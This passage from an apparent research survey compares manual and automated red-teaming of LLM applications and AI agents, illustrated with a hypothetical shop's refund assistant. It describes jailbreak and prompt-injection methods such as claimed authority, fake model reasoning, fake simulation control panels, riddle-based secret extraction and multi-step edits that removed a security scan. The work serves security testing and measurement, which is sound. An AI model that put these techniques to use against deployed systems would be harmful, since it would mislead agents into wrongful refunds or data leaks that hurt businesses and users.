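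To reproduce a result, the tester sends the attack again in a new conversation and counts how often it works. Having the grader judge the old reply again is much less useful, because a wrong verdict will usually come back unchanged. Biskupski and Kleber had their best graders judge every example five times, and the verdicts agreed at least 95% of the time. Failing to reproduce a success doesn't prove it was a false alarm. An attack that works 1% of the time has an 82% chance of failing 20 times in a row. The testing tool should therefore save the tool calls and server logs from the original run, which may be the only evidence of a rare success.

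To show impact, the tester finds out what the attacker gained. For a refund, the tester checks that money would have left the shop and that the customer wasn't entitled to it. For the staff page, the tester checks that the planted secret appears in the reply and decides whether the rest of the page matters.

**Removing duplicates.** Dziemian and colleagues deleted identical attacks on the same model and scenario. A program can do this easily, but reworded versions of the same attack remain. The 95 real alarms in the refund example might all come from one missing check inside `issue_refund`. The developer would then need one report about that check, with a few varied prompts as evidence. A program can group alarms by the tool the model called, but finding the common cause usually means looking at the code.

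**Rating severity.** Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model poses much more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. Similarly, two attacks on the shop could have the same wording and the same verdict from the grader but differ in severity, depending on what `issue_refund` allows. If it pays only the customer's own card, and only the price of the order, a successful attack costs the shop one kettle's price. If it accepts any order and any card, an attacker can keep repeating the theft.

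### Are graders becoming good enough?

Recent results suggest that people could soon stop reading most replies. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), GPT-4o's verdicts on jailbreak replies had an agreement score of 0.983 with the majority verdict of three experts. The experts' agreement score with one another was 0.991. In *RedDarwin* (2026), a newer grader agreed with one person on 95 of 100 replies and with another on 96. It marked 47 replies as successes, while the two people marked 42 and 45.

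But a tester whose attempts rarely succeed needs a much lower false-alarm rate than these studies can establish. Suppose again that 1% of attempts work and the grader catches 95% of them. For nine in ten of its reported successes to be real, the grader can wrongly flag only about one failed attempt in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that it is this accurate, people would have to label about 3,000 failed attempts and find that the grader flagged none of them. *RedDarwin*'s sample was 100 replies, roughly half of them failures.

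The false-alarm rate can also rise during an attack. In *ATTCK-R*, the grader's feedback guides the attacker, so the search may find harmless replies that the grader marks as harmful instead of truly harmful ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that errors remain even after developers improve a grader's prompt or train it on human labels.

Better evidence may help more than a better grader. *SynChain* (2026) tested attacks on agents that operate a computer, and its grader judged each attack from evidence of what the agent had done. People who saw the agent's log, final reply and output files agreed with the grader on 96 of 100 runs, and all four disagreements were false alarms. For the shop's refunds, a short program could check each attempt without a grader by comparing the payment records before and after, but it would first need a list of the customers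 entitled to refunds.

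## What does manual probing add?

A person probing an application by hand might write a few dozen prompts in the time a fuzzing tool takes to send thousands. People who defend manual probing usually say that humans invent new attacks, understand context and recognise harm. The evidence differs for these three claims.

### How a skilled tester works by hand

The tester first learns what the application is for and what text reaches its model. TrustedSec's *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment*, a sales page for a "primarily manual" service, describes starting with the inputs the model relies on, such as prompts and reference documents. The firm's testers then examine how the model interacts with the API and look for flaws in the business logic behind it. At the shop, they would learn the refund policy, that help pages include customer comments, and that the assistant can call `issue_refund`.

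Next, the tester picks a harm worth demonstrating. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the possible impact and working backwards to the routes an attacker could take. The worst outcome for the shop might be a refund for a stranger's order, paid to the attacker's card. The tester then has three things to check: whether the model will request the refund, whether `issue_refund` will accept the order, and whether it will accept the card. Someone who started from a list of jailbreaks might spend the first day on less harmful results, such as getting the assistant to swear.

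The tester usually can't see the system prompt or the code behind the tools, so has to guess. If the assistant says it refunds only damaged goods, the tester might guess that this rule exists only in the system prompt. A good guess is one that a test could prove wrong. To test this guess, the tester could buy a digital gift card and report that it arrived cracked. If the shop pays the refund, `issue_refund` can't be checking such claims properly.

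Testers can also experiment on a copy. *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) describes red teamers who wrote their own system prompt, with a secret answer and an order never to reveal it. Because they knew the answer, they could tell whether an attack had really extracted it.

Testers can also learn from refusals, although a generic one such as "I can't help with that" reveals little. If the model replies that "refunds above £100 need a supervisor", the tester can try asking for two refunds of £60. The model may have made up the limit, so the tester treats it as a lead to check. *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, a paper from NVIDIA, reports that experienced testers sense when a refusal is coming and back off or start a new chat. If the model seems close to complying, they keep trying slight variations. The paper attributes this to intuition, but automated attacks such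 as Crescendo also change their approach after a refusal.

A careful tester changes one thing at a time. Someone who switches language, changes the order number and claims to be a manager all in one message can't tell which change mattered if the attack succeeds. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that could read images. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the instructions appeared as text on an image, which suggested that the image input was the weak spot.

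Because replies vary, the tester sends each version several times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier messages can't affect the result. One red teamer told Inie and colleagues that once a model puts werewolves in a story, the only remedy is to undo steps until they are gone.

Finally, the tester looks for ways to combine small weaknesses. In one Microsoft operation, the red team first used prompt injections in less widely used languages to find out which internal Python functions an application had. It then used an indirect injection to make the application write a script that called those functions. Running the script let the team extract users' private data. The team wrote the injections by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how long this took or whether anyone tried it with a tool, so the case doesn't show that automation would have failed.

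### Red teaming in the winter of 2022–23

Inie and colleagues describe more fully how people attack models by hand. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They started with the people most active in sharing jailbreaks online and asked each one to suggest others. The group included machine-learning engineers, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

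The study used grounded theory, in which researchers build a theory from what people tell them instead of testing a hypothesis chosen in advance. The researchers labelled more than 2,000 passages from almost 27 hours of recordings, grouped the labels into categories, and stopped recruiting when new interviews added little.

"Summon a Demon and Bind It" identifies five defining characteristics of LLM red teaming. Red teaming seeks a model's limits, has no malicious intent, is manual, is a team effort, and requires an "alchemist mindset", which means mixing things together without knowing why they work. The teamwork was mostly informal, and people borrowed and adapted prompts that others had posted.

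Two of the five partly reflect whom the researchers chose to study. They recruited people who shared their attacks openly, and such people are less likely to be criminals. They were also specifically interested in manual work, so the study can't show that red teaming has to be manual. NVIDIA, where Derczynski worked, draws on the study when it calls red teaming "a distinctly human activity", which is a stronger claim than the interviews can support.

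The researchers also sorted the attacks into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Stop sequences, which make the model treat the user's input as finished, appear under two strategies, so the total of 35 includes them twice.

| Category | Strategies | Examples of techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encoding; prompt injection; stylizing | Writing in Base64; telling the model to ignore its instructions; using formal language |
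| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning | Asking for slightly more each turn; hinting at a group of people without naming it |
| Possible worlds | Emulations; world building | Having the model imitate a computer with no restrictions; describing a world with opposite rules |
| Fictionalizing | Switching genres; re-storying; roleplaying | Asking for a poem; redirecting a story; claiming authority |
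| Stratagems | Scattershot; meta-prompting | Regenerating the reply; asking the model how to word the request |

By the time the study came out in January 2025, many of the techniques no longer worked on the most popular models. Inie and colleagues note that techniques go out of date sooner than strategies. Automated tools also now use many of the listed techniques. Encoding a prompt, escalating over several turns and regenerating a reply are standard features of fuzzing tools.

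Some of the old ideas still work. Claims of authority, for example, appeared in almost all of the successful attacks by CtH, the trained attacker that Damianakis and Psounis tested. One of the 28 interviewees had predicted that attacks that exploit unclear limits on what is appropriate would outlast blunt orders to ignore instructions. Claims of authority fit that prediction fairly well, since a model often can't check who is writing.

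The interviews also showed that most of the red teamers kept no organised record of their prompts and the replies, although many thought they should. This weakness of manual work matters less to a hobbyist than to a penetration tester, whose client needs to reproduce the attack. Sending the chat through an intercepting proxy solves most of this problem.

### Why Microsoft automated part of the work

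Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues say testing everything by hand became impractical because Microsoft was building many more AI products, and each offered more to attack as models began to handle images and audio and use tools.

The team built PyRIT in response, and moved from fully manual probing to manual probing with automated support. PyRIT lets them try many more variations of an attack. It also lets them repeat an attack often enough to estimate how likely it is to work, which is tedious by hand.

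They still advise against using such tools to remove people from the process. In their view, people must decide which risks matter, design attacks that cross several parts of a system, and define kinds of harm that no existing test covers. They also want people who know the relevant subject, language and culture, and who can imagine how a reply would affect a user in distress. Several of these reasons matter more when testing for harmful content than for a wrongful refund.

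Bullwinkel and colleagues have used both methods extensively, so their opinion is worth taking seriously. But they don't report how many flaws were found by hand and how many with PyRIT, or how long each method took.

Other practitioners have been less happy with automated tools. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Of 15 red teamers, 11 had high hopes for automation but did not rely on the available tools, which they called inaccurate, weak or unsuited to their needs. But one red teamer used ChatGPT to rewrite pieces of misinformation into many versions for testing, and the whole team adopted the method.

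More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, and the study focused on harm to users from AI-generated content. The tools have also improved since then, as Walton found. The result is therefore better evidence of frustration with earlier tools than of what current ones can do.

### Do people still find the new attacks?

NVIDIA argues that a tester has to look for new attacks, because developers can patch a model against any public list of prompts. Once a person finds an exploit, NVIDIA stores it in garak, a program that repeats the attack on other models.

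But automated systems now make some of the discoveries too. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents AHA, a system that investigates why attacks on coding agents work. Its targets were Claude Code and Codex, commercial agents that can edit files and run commands.

AHA works much like a careful manual tester. One AI agent proposes a hypothesis about a weakness and states what observation would refute it. A second agent writes an attack based on the hypothesis, and the system runs it on an isolated copy of the target. A third agent compares the target's actions with the hypothesis and marks the hypothesis as confirmed, falsified or inconclusive. Every ten rounds, another agent looks for gaps and for attacks that merely exploit the scoring.

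For example, one hypothesis was that the target accepts a claim of ownership in place of proof. If the target checked who owned the resource, the hypothesis would be wrong. AHA confirmed the hypothesis eight times and never refuted it.

AHA keeps a hypothesis, which Mao and colleagues call a vulnerability concept, only if it has at least three confirmations and one successful attack. It also has to pass a confidence test:

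(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

With three confirmations and one refutation, the concept scores 4/6, or 0.67, and passes. A second refutation lowers the score to 4/7, or 0.57, and the concept fails. This protects against keeping an explanation because of a lucky success.

The system found 117 concepts across 18 combinations of agent, model and benchmark. Mao and colleagues then tested them on new tasks, allowing one attack per task and no retries. AHA succeeded in an average of 47.0% of tasks, compared with 32.8% for the best of five other automated methods. AHA's average fell by 13.4 percentage points when the researchers removed the requirement to state what would refute each hypothesis. Making falsifiable guesses therefore seems to help automated systems as well as human testers.

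The attacks published with the three benchmarks are a tougher comparison for AHA. They averaged 37.0% (calculated from the paper's results), higher than any of the five rival methods, and did slightly better than AHA on one benchmark. None of these comparisons involved people attacking the agents live, so they don't show that AHA is better than a skilled tester.

In these tests, Claude Code and Codex ran on the Chinese models MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the results may not carry over to the Anthropic and OpenAI models that customers normally use with these tools.

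AHA had to propose mechanisms that weren't already in its own record, which is a much weaker requirement than proposing ones that were new to the world. Its concepts fall into eight families, including claimed authorization, fictional reframing and hijacking of the task's goal. These three resemble entries in the list that Inie and colleagues compiled from interviews in 2022–23.

But the details were often specific to coding agents. In one attack, each of six messages asked for a routine edit to a configuration file. Together the edits removed a security scan from the software release process. A human tester who found that would probably get credit for a new attack, even though splitting a harmful request into harmless steps is an old idea. It would be unfair to hold AHA to a higher standard, especially since the people in the 2022–23 study also built on one another's prompts.

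AHA still depended on a lot of human input. The researchers took its tasks, harmful goals and success tests from existing benchmarks, specified which text the attacker could change, and designed the research loop. For indirect attacks, they also supplied examples from Dziemian and colleagues' competition among human attackers. The system therefore searched for new ways to reach goals it had been given.

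A person can more easily abandon the original goal when something odd turns up, as the Quarkslab testers did when they saw a chat window display an image. AI can do this too, since CodeWall's agent found its own way into McKinsey's assistant. People are no longer the only ones who find new techniques, but they still have an advantage over tools restricted to a fixed set of goals and inputs.

### Who understands the context?

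A person can read the shop's refund policy, talk to its staff and work out what an attacker would want. But many red teamers know little about the people who use the systems they test. Ren and colleagues found that few of their participants used research on users to decide what to look for. Participants also gave vague and inconsistent answers when asked whom the testing was supposed to protect.

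Some participants had little room to use their judgment. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A fixed program could do much of this work. A human tester adds knowledge of the context only if they are also allowed to look beyond the list.

Experts can also lack the knowledge a project needs. Psychologists advised one company on a therapy chatbot, but they weren't familiar with how generative AI worked. The psychological questionnaires they knew were sound, but often confused or annoyed users when an AI sent them. However, one participant said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines and become less creative.

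Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found a similar neglect of context among the 22 people they interviewed about red-teaming datasets. Twenty saw red teaming mainly as a search through possible prompts, and 19 tested only single messages, not conversations. One participant, however, started by asking what the application was for, because its domain and purpose determine which test prompts suit it.

This sample is weaker evidence about penetration testers, because 15 of the 22 participants were PhD students and the researchers excluded projects on security exploits. A penetration tester can also ask a client about its business, whereas someone building a general dataset has no particular business to learn about.

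Human testers' advantage comes largely from access to information. A model that receives an online shop's refund policy and API documentation can use them too. But suppose the shop's staff have an unwritten practice of approving refunds without evidence in December. A tester might learn this by talking to the support team, then try the same request on the shop's assistant. For an automated tool to do the same, someone would have to include the practice in its input or allow it to question the staff.

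### Who should judge the harm?

Participants in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues generally trusted people more than models to judge whether a reply was harmful. Yet only eight of the 22 reported using human evaluation, and most had no particular criteria for choosing the evaluators. Some relied on students or colleagues, and one hired anonymous workers online but acknowledged that these workers might rush.

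The researchers were sometimes uncertain of their own judgments. One was unsure whether prompts about smoking weed were harmful, because the law differed between the researcher's home country and the country where the research took place. Others couldn't tell whether quoting song lyrics violated copyright. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. On some jailbreak tests, automated graders already agree with people almost as often as people agree with one another, so simply adding a person may not improve the grading.

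A better reason for the shop to involve people is that someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, for example whether the shop can tolerate an occasional wrongful refund on a £30 kettle but not on a £900 coffee machine. A model could estimate the losses and suggest a severity rating. But even if its estimate is better than the managers', the decision belongs to them because the shop pays for the mistakes and answers to its customers.

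Managers also have reasons to play down a problem. Most of the red teaming that Ren and colleagues heard about took place after developers had finished the software, when repairs are expensive and may delay a release. One boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. In another case, testers got into a weather-prediction system through a back door and paused its connected sensors. Managers became furious and ordered them to stop, although the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

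Ren and colleagues suggest that automated tools could help red teamers get their findings accepted. That may be optimistic, since managers who ignore a tester's report can also ignore a tool's dashboard. Testers can at least report what happened, such as the paused sensors, separately from how serious it is. Managers can then dispute the severity rating, but they will find it harder to deny that the attack worked.

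## Do people or automated attacks succeed more often?

Three studies give success rates for both people and automated attacks, and their results conflict. On a puzzle website, users who ran scripts solved more puzzles than users who typed their attempts by hand. In a contest against AI agents, people as a group beat an automated search. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red, its in-house attacking model, had done far better than human contestants. Much of the conflict arises because the studies counted success in different units and gave people and automated attacks very different numbers of attempts.

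### Scripts against typing on a puzzle website

Crucible is a free website where visitors attack language models in a series of puzzles, many of which hide a secret string called a flag. Visitors can type into a chat window or send messages from a program, for which the site supplies sample Python code. Dreadnode owns Crucible and also makes one of the four attack tools that Zhou and colleagues compared.

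Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of these puzzles. They treated each user's work on each puzzle as one case, and counted it as a success if the user ever solved the puzzle. The site verified solutions with signed tokens, so the results don't depend on a grader's opinion.

| How the user worked | Cases | Solved |
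|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both automation and typing | 187 | 63.1% |

The last two rows split the 347 cases in the second row. These rates are high because users could keep trying. Only about 2% of individual messages succeeded.

The automated attacks still depended on people, who picked the puzzle, wrote or adapted the script and decided when to stop. The study therefore gives testers a useful comparison of people who used scripts and people who didn't, but it doesn't compare people with machines.

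Mulla and colleagues describe one successful attack in each style. In the first, a chatbot could search a database of films but had to protect a table called "concessions", which held snack prices and the flag. An automated session sent 614 messages, trying different database commands and phrasings. The last message misspelt the table's name as "confessions", put it inside a comment and told the model that the query was safe and permitted. The chatbot replied that the request was not permitted, then listed the snacks and the flag. A grader that looked for refusal words would have marked the attack as a failure.

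In the second example, a person needed only twelve messages to extract a 204-character secret from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The successful message asked for a riddle about a string beginning with "g", but told the model to leave out the riddle and write only the answer.

Mulla and colleagues argue that a person would probably have given up on the database after dozens of failures, and that an automated system would have struggled to invent the riddle. The first claim is plausible. The second is weaker now that attacking models routinely write stories and role-plays, since a riddle isn't much harder. Two hand-picked successes also can't show how often either approach works.

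### Why the scripted cases did better

Persistence probably explains a lot of the gap. A user who got bored and left after three messages counts as a manual failure, and few people who write a script would give up that quickly.

The labelling method made this worse. The website didn't record whether a message came from a script, so the researchers had to infer it. They divided each user's activity into sessions, starting a new one after a gap of more than five minutes. They labelled sessions of ten or fewer messages as manual, so a script that failed after eight messages would count as manual. Sessions with over 1,000 messages, or more than 40 in a minute, were labelled automated, and a trained classifier and two language models helped to label the rest.

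According to the paper, automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. The automated average can't be right for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the study's total. If the manual average is correct, the remaining attempts come to about 72 per automated session, which is still nine times the manual average.

Skill is another likely cause. Users chose their own method, and someone who can write a program to attack a model probably knows more about attacks than the average visitor. About 41% of users never solved a puzzle. Mulla and colleagues didn't measure experience, so they couldn't separate the benefit of a script from the ability of the person who wrote it.

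They do discuss puzzle difficulty, but it doesn't seem to explain the gap. Scripts should be more common on hard puzzles, because a user who can solve a puzzle by hand in five minutes has no reason to write one. But if the scripted cases had succeeded at the manual rate for the same puzzles, roughly 48% would have worked, almost the same as the manual rate overall. The automated rate was higher than the manual rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles, although many had only a few automated cases.

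The finding that manual attacks are faster when they succeed is less reliable. The paper reports median solving times of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, and calls this a 5.2-fold difference, but it is nearly eightfold. For the film database puzzle, the text gives a typical manual solving time of 167 minutes, but the results table shows that nobody solved it by hand. For another puzzle, manual solvers were 6.7 times faster according to the text but hundreds of times slower according to the table. Both figures could be correct if the text uses medians and the table uses averages, because the clock kept running when a user left a puzzle and came back weeks later, which would raise the average. The labelling rule also makes manual solving look faster, because it tends to count the shortest solutions as manual.

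Most of the puzzles used models that are now very old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral. All seven authors worked for Dreadnode, which sells automated testing. The general finding is still believable, because a tester who can send many more messages will usually solve more puzzles. But the 22-point gap is a poor estimate of how much a given tester would gain by writing a script.

### Do the data show that mixing is best?

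Mulla and colleagues recommend that people think of promising attacks and programs explore variations. That is a sensible way to work, but their results don't support it. The mixed cases succeeded less often than the purely automated ones, which, taken at face value, would suggest using automation alone.

The mixed group's lower success rate is weak evidence about whether adding a script helped, because the group may include many people who were already stuck. Suppose one user attacks a puzzle by hand for an evening, fails, and writes a script the next day. That case counts as mixed, but it would have counted as manual if the user had succeeded on the first evening. Another user who already has a script from a similar puzzle and solves this one immediately counts as purely automated.

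A case counted as mixed if it included at least one session of each kind, even if the sessions didn't follow the recommended order. Dreadnode could test whether mixing helps by randomly assigning users to type, use scripts or do both.

### A crowd against one automated search

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of them were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

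People and an automated search both attacked some of the defences. The two methods overlapped on 29 indirect prompt injection scenarios, each pairing a defence with a particular model in AgentDojo, a test bed of simulated office and travel agents.

The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attacks, while another model scored the results from 1 to 10. The search could send the target up to 800 queries per scenario. The human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote one attack at a time and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

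At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 20 (69%). Three contestants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The best contestant was only about two scenarios ahead of the search, so another run of it might have reversed the order.

Nasr and colleagues warn that the comparison is uneven. It sets a large group of people, though usually fewer than 500 per scenario, against one run of a program. If 300 people each have an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%, compared with 1% for a single run with the same odds as one person. The search's results varied a lot from run to run, so the researchers expect that restarting it several times would have helped considerably. More queries in the same run might not have helped, because the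 search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

The study also found that people collectively needed fewer queries than the automated search, with the best participant using as few as 50. But it seems to count each participant's queries separately. If 300 people send 50 queries each, the target receives 15,000, compared with at most 800 from the automated search.

The contestants ranged from beginners to experts, and some may have used scripts to send attacks repeatedly. Contestants could spend a week on one scenario and five minutes on another, while the automated search had the same limit for each. The prizes rewarded short attacks as well as successful ones. Human judges reviewed contestants' appeals against the automatic verdict, and these reviews could have turned some recorded failures into successes.

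The average contestant would have scored much lower than the contestants as a group. In one challenge with a travel agent running on GPT-5, the success rate per submission rounds to 0.0%, yet Nasr and colleagues report that contestants beat every challenge. The human success rate on the same task can therefore be close to 0% or 100%, depending on whether it is measured per submission or for the whole group.

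The crowd's result is relevant to a company that opens its assistant to a public contest, but the individual scores are more useful to the shop, which might hire one or two testers. By those scores, a very good human tester and a single automated search were about equal in late 2025.

### New attacks against old ones

AgentDojo's stock attack, which uses fixed text, succeeded in none of the 29 scenarios. The difference in success rate between it and either adaptive method was therefore much larger than the difference between the best person and the search.

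The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had found something similar in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which tested one of AgentDojo's agents running on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of the simulated office tasks, then tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, including banking and travel, which the red teamers hadn't used to develop them.

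CAISI compared new attacks with old ones, so its result doesn't show that people outperform automation. CAISI doesn't say how much the red teamers relied on automated tools to write the new attacks, and an automated search that adapted to the same model might also have beaten 11%. The result is good evidence that a fixed list of attacks can make a system look much safer than it is.

CAISI also repeated attacks on five harmful tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. A program that gets 25 attempts can therefore look better than a person who gets one, even if both use the same attack. The average also covered very different harms, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom, so two attackers with the same average could pose very different risks.

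### What the large injection contest measured

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed in March 2026 involved only human attackers, so it can't show whether people or programs do better, but OpenAI later used its scenarios to test GPT-Red.

The contest ran for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Contestants could see the conversation that led up to the attack and knew exactly what harmful action they had to cause. They could try an attack, read the agent's response and revise the text before submitting it for judging. Real attackers rarely have this much information. But each attack got only one turn with the agent, so contestants couldn't build up to a request over several messages.

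The success rate again depends on the unit:

| What the contest counted | Successes |
|---|---|
| Attempts, all models together | 3.2% |
| Attacks submitted for judging, all models together | 12.8% |
| Scenarios broken at least once, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.1% |
| Scenarios broken at least once, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% |

Even the overall rates mostly reflect a fairly small group, because the 50 most active of the 464 contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity. An average over all contestants would also hide how well one person did. That person contributed all 63 attacks in the most widely successful family, which told the agent it was in a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. With minor changes of wording, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

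CAISI argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that contests give a better idea of how defences would hold up against real attackers, who keep changing their methods. This is a good reason to hold contests, but adaptive automated attacks change their methods too. Gray Swan, the company that ran this competition, also sells automated red-teaming tools.

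### GPT-Red against the contestants

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI trained its attacker, starting from GPT-5.5. The attacker earns a reward if its injection makes another model carry out the attack, and the defending model earns a reward if it resists and finishes its original task. Both models keep learning, so the attacker has to find new attacks as the old ones stop working.

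In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so the researchers trained GPT-Red against many different defenders at once. They used about as much computation as OpenAI had spent on reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models.

GPT-Red can test drafts on the target before it submits a final attack. Each test shows what the target did, and often how likely the target was to produce each word. During development, GPT-Red can also receive feedback from models that judge the attempt.

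Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people by taking scenarios from the contest, removing the human attacks and having GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red hadn't trained on these scenarios. It succeeded in 84% of them and people in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *GPT-Red* (2026).

The 13% is hard to reconcile with the contest results. Contestants broke 35.1% of the scenarios for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model there, so together they must have broken at least that share with GPT-5.1. OpenAI used an internal copy of the contest, which may have differed from the original. More likely, the 13% is the success rate of a typical human attack rather than the share of scenarios the contestants broke together, since Wallace and colleagues call their measure an average attack success rate. If so, the comparison is between an average human attack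 and one that GPT-Red had already tested and improved.

The results for ordinary GPT-5.5 help separate the effect of access to the target from the effect of training. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack and could not query the target, and much better when it could test its drafts on the target. GPT-Red, which had both access and special training, did best. Part of its lead over people may therefore come from how many drafts it could test, although the human contestants could also revise their attacks.

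Even with these doubts, the result is strong evidence of progress. By mid-2026, a leading model with access to the target could probably write a working injection for a given scenario more reliably than most contestants. It is still unclear whether it could beat the best contestant, or all of them together. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

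People and GPT-Red also found some of the same strategies. One of GPT-Red's most effective attacks imitates the target's reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's plan as its own. Contestants used fake reasoning in about 13,900 attempts. It had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, but that rate was only 4.3%.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the same contest scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against the new model less than 4% of the time. None of the saved human attacks worked, after the researchers corrected one grading mistake, but the contestants had written them for older models and had no chance to adapt them. Because GPT-5.6 was trained to resist GPT-Red, people who attack differently might now succeed against it more often than GPT-Red does, which a new contest could test.

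GPT-Red has also attacked a system outside these simulations, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, sets the prices and talks to customers on Slack. After practising on a simulated version, GPT-Red persuaded the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. The price attack included false details that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

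The same trick could work on the shop's assistant. But the vending-machine test had no human attackers for comparison, so it shows only that GPT-Red can do this kind of work. A skilled person who could practise on the simulation might also have managed all three.

A tester hired by the shop can't use GPT-Red, and none of the tools that Zhou and colleagues tested got an unauthorised refund from their web shop. GPT-Red's success rate is therefore better evidence of what automation can achieve than of what the shop would get from a tool it could install today.

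### What would a fair comparison hold equal?

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when an attack success rate can count as a measurement of a system's safety or an attack's strength. A rate means little unless readers know how hard the attacker tried. To compare people with automation, researchers would also have to decide which kinds of effort to hold equal.

A comparison between human testers and automated tools can't hold every condition equal at once. Suppose a human tester costs £100 an hour and sends a shop's AI assistant 20 messages an hour, or £5 per message. Each message has a 0.5% chance of getting a wrongful refund. An automated tool costs £400 to set up and 5p per message, and each of its messages has a 0.02% chance. The table assumes every attempt is independent.

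| What is equal | Tester's chance of at least one refund | Tool's chance of at least one refund |
|---|---|---|
| 200 messages each | 63% | 4% |
| £1,000 each | 63% | 91% |

With £1,000, the tester can send 200 messages and the tool 12,000. The tester's messages are 25 times as likely to work, but the tool sends 60 times as many, so it gets more successes for the same money. The first row matters more if the shop limits the number of messages or notices a flood of strange requests, and the second matters more if the test runs on a private copy. A good study would report both. It would also report the hours the tester and the tool each took, because the shop may need an answer before a release.

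A cost comparison between people and automated tools should include the cost of building the tool. OpenAI used a very large amount of computation to train GPT-Red, but it can spread that cost over many tests. Training a person also costs money. The full cost matters to a company deciding whether to develop its own automated attacker, while a shop buying one assessment may only need to know the price of the service.

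Skill is harder to equalise than money. Researchers should recruit testers with known experience and randomly assign them to write attacks by hand, run a tool or do both. The people running the tool need similar experience, since a badly formatted request can make even a good tool fail. Researchers should compare one person with one run, or ten people with ten fresh runs. They should also report individual results, because a client hires particular testers, whose results may differ from the average.

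People and automated tools also need the same access. If the tool can read the system prompt, see every tool call or practise on a copy of the assistant, the person should be able to as well. If the tool receives word probabilities that a real attacker couldn't obtain, the study should also test it without them. The display can differ, because a person may need a readable summary of a log that a program can process directly.

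Researchers should use the same method to judge every result, preferably checking the shop's payment records rather than relying on a grader's opinion. If human testers can appeal a failed verdict, someone should also review the tool's failures. The target should stay the same throughout the study, because a model update halfway through could help whichever side went second.

If the true success rates were 75% for people and 69% for a tool, as they were for the best contestant and the search, the study would need to be large. With a separate set of scenarios for each side, it would need about 870 per side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Giving both sides the same scenarios would normally reduce that number, but 29 would still be far too few. A controlled study has compared penetration testers and AI agents more directly, but on an ordinary network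 rather than an LLM application.

Finally, the researchers should record which scenarios each side broke. If the tester and the tool each break 70% of the scenarios, they might break the same ones, and the shop could save money by using only one of them. But they might instead break every scenario between them, in which case using only one would miss 30% of the scenarios that can be broken.

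## What changes when an AI agent runs the test?

A fuzzer attacks only the target its operator chooses, even if it adapts by rewriting its prompts after each refusal. A testing agent receives a broader goal, such as finding out how a customer could take money from a shop, and decides what to attack and which tools to use.

TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, a practitioner's account from November 2026, describes how AI testing agents work. A language model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the result to pick the next action. Most of the actions are familiar: the agent might use Nmap to find computers and the services they offer, or nuclei to check for known flaws, then adjust a request with curl or write a short script. The useful change is that the agent follows up on what it finds. If an exposed file contains a password, the agent can check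 whether the password works and what it opens.

In the shop, an agent might read the JavaScript behind the chat window and find the address of the chat endpoint. It uses curl to request chat 5001 with Dana's cookie and receives a conversation belonging to Sam, the second test customer. The conversation mentions an order number, so the agent asks the assistant to refund that order to Dana's card. When the assistant refuses, the agent looks for a way to call the refund function directly. A scanner could have requested the chat and a fuzzer could have sent the messages, but neither would normally take the order number from the chat and use it in a message.

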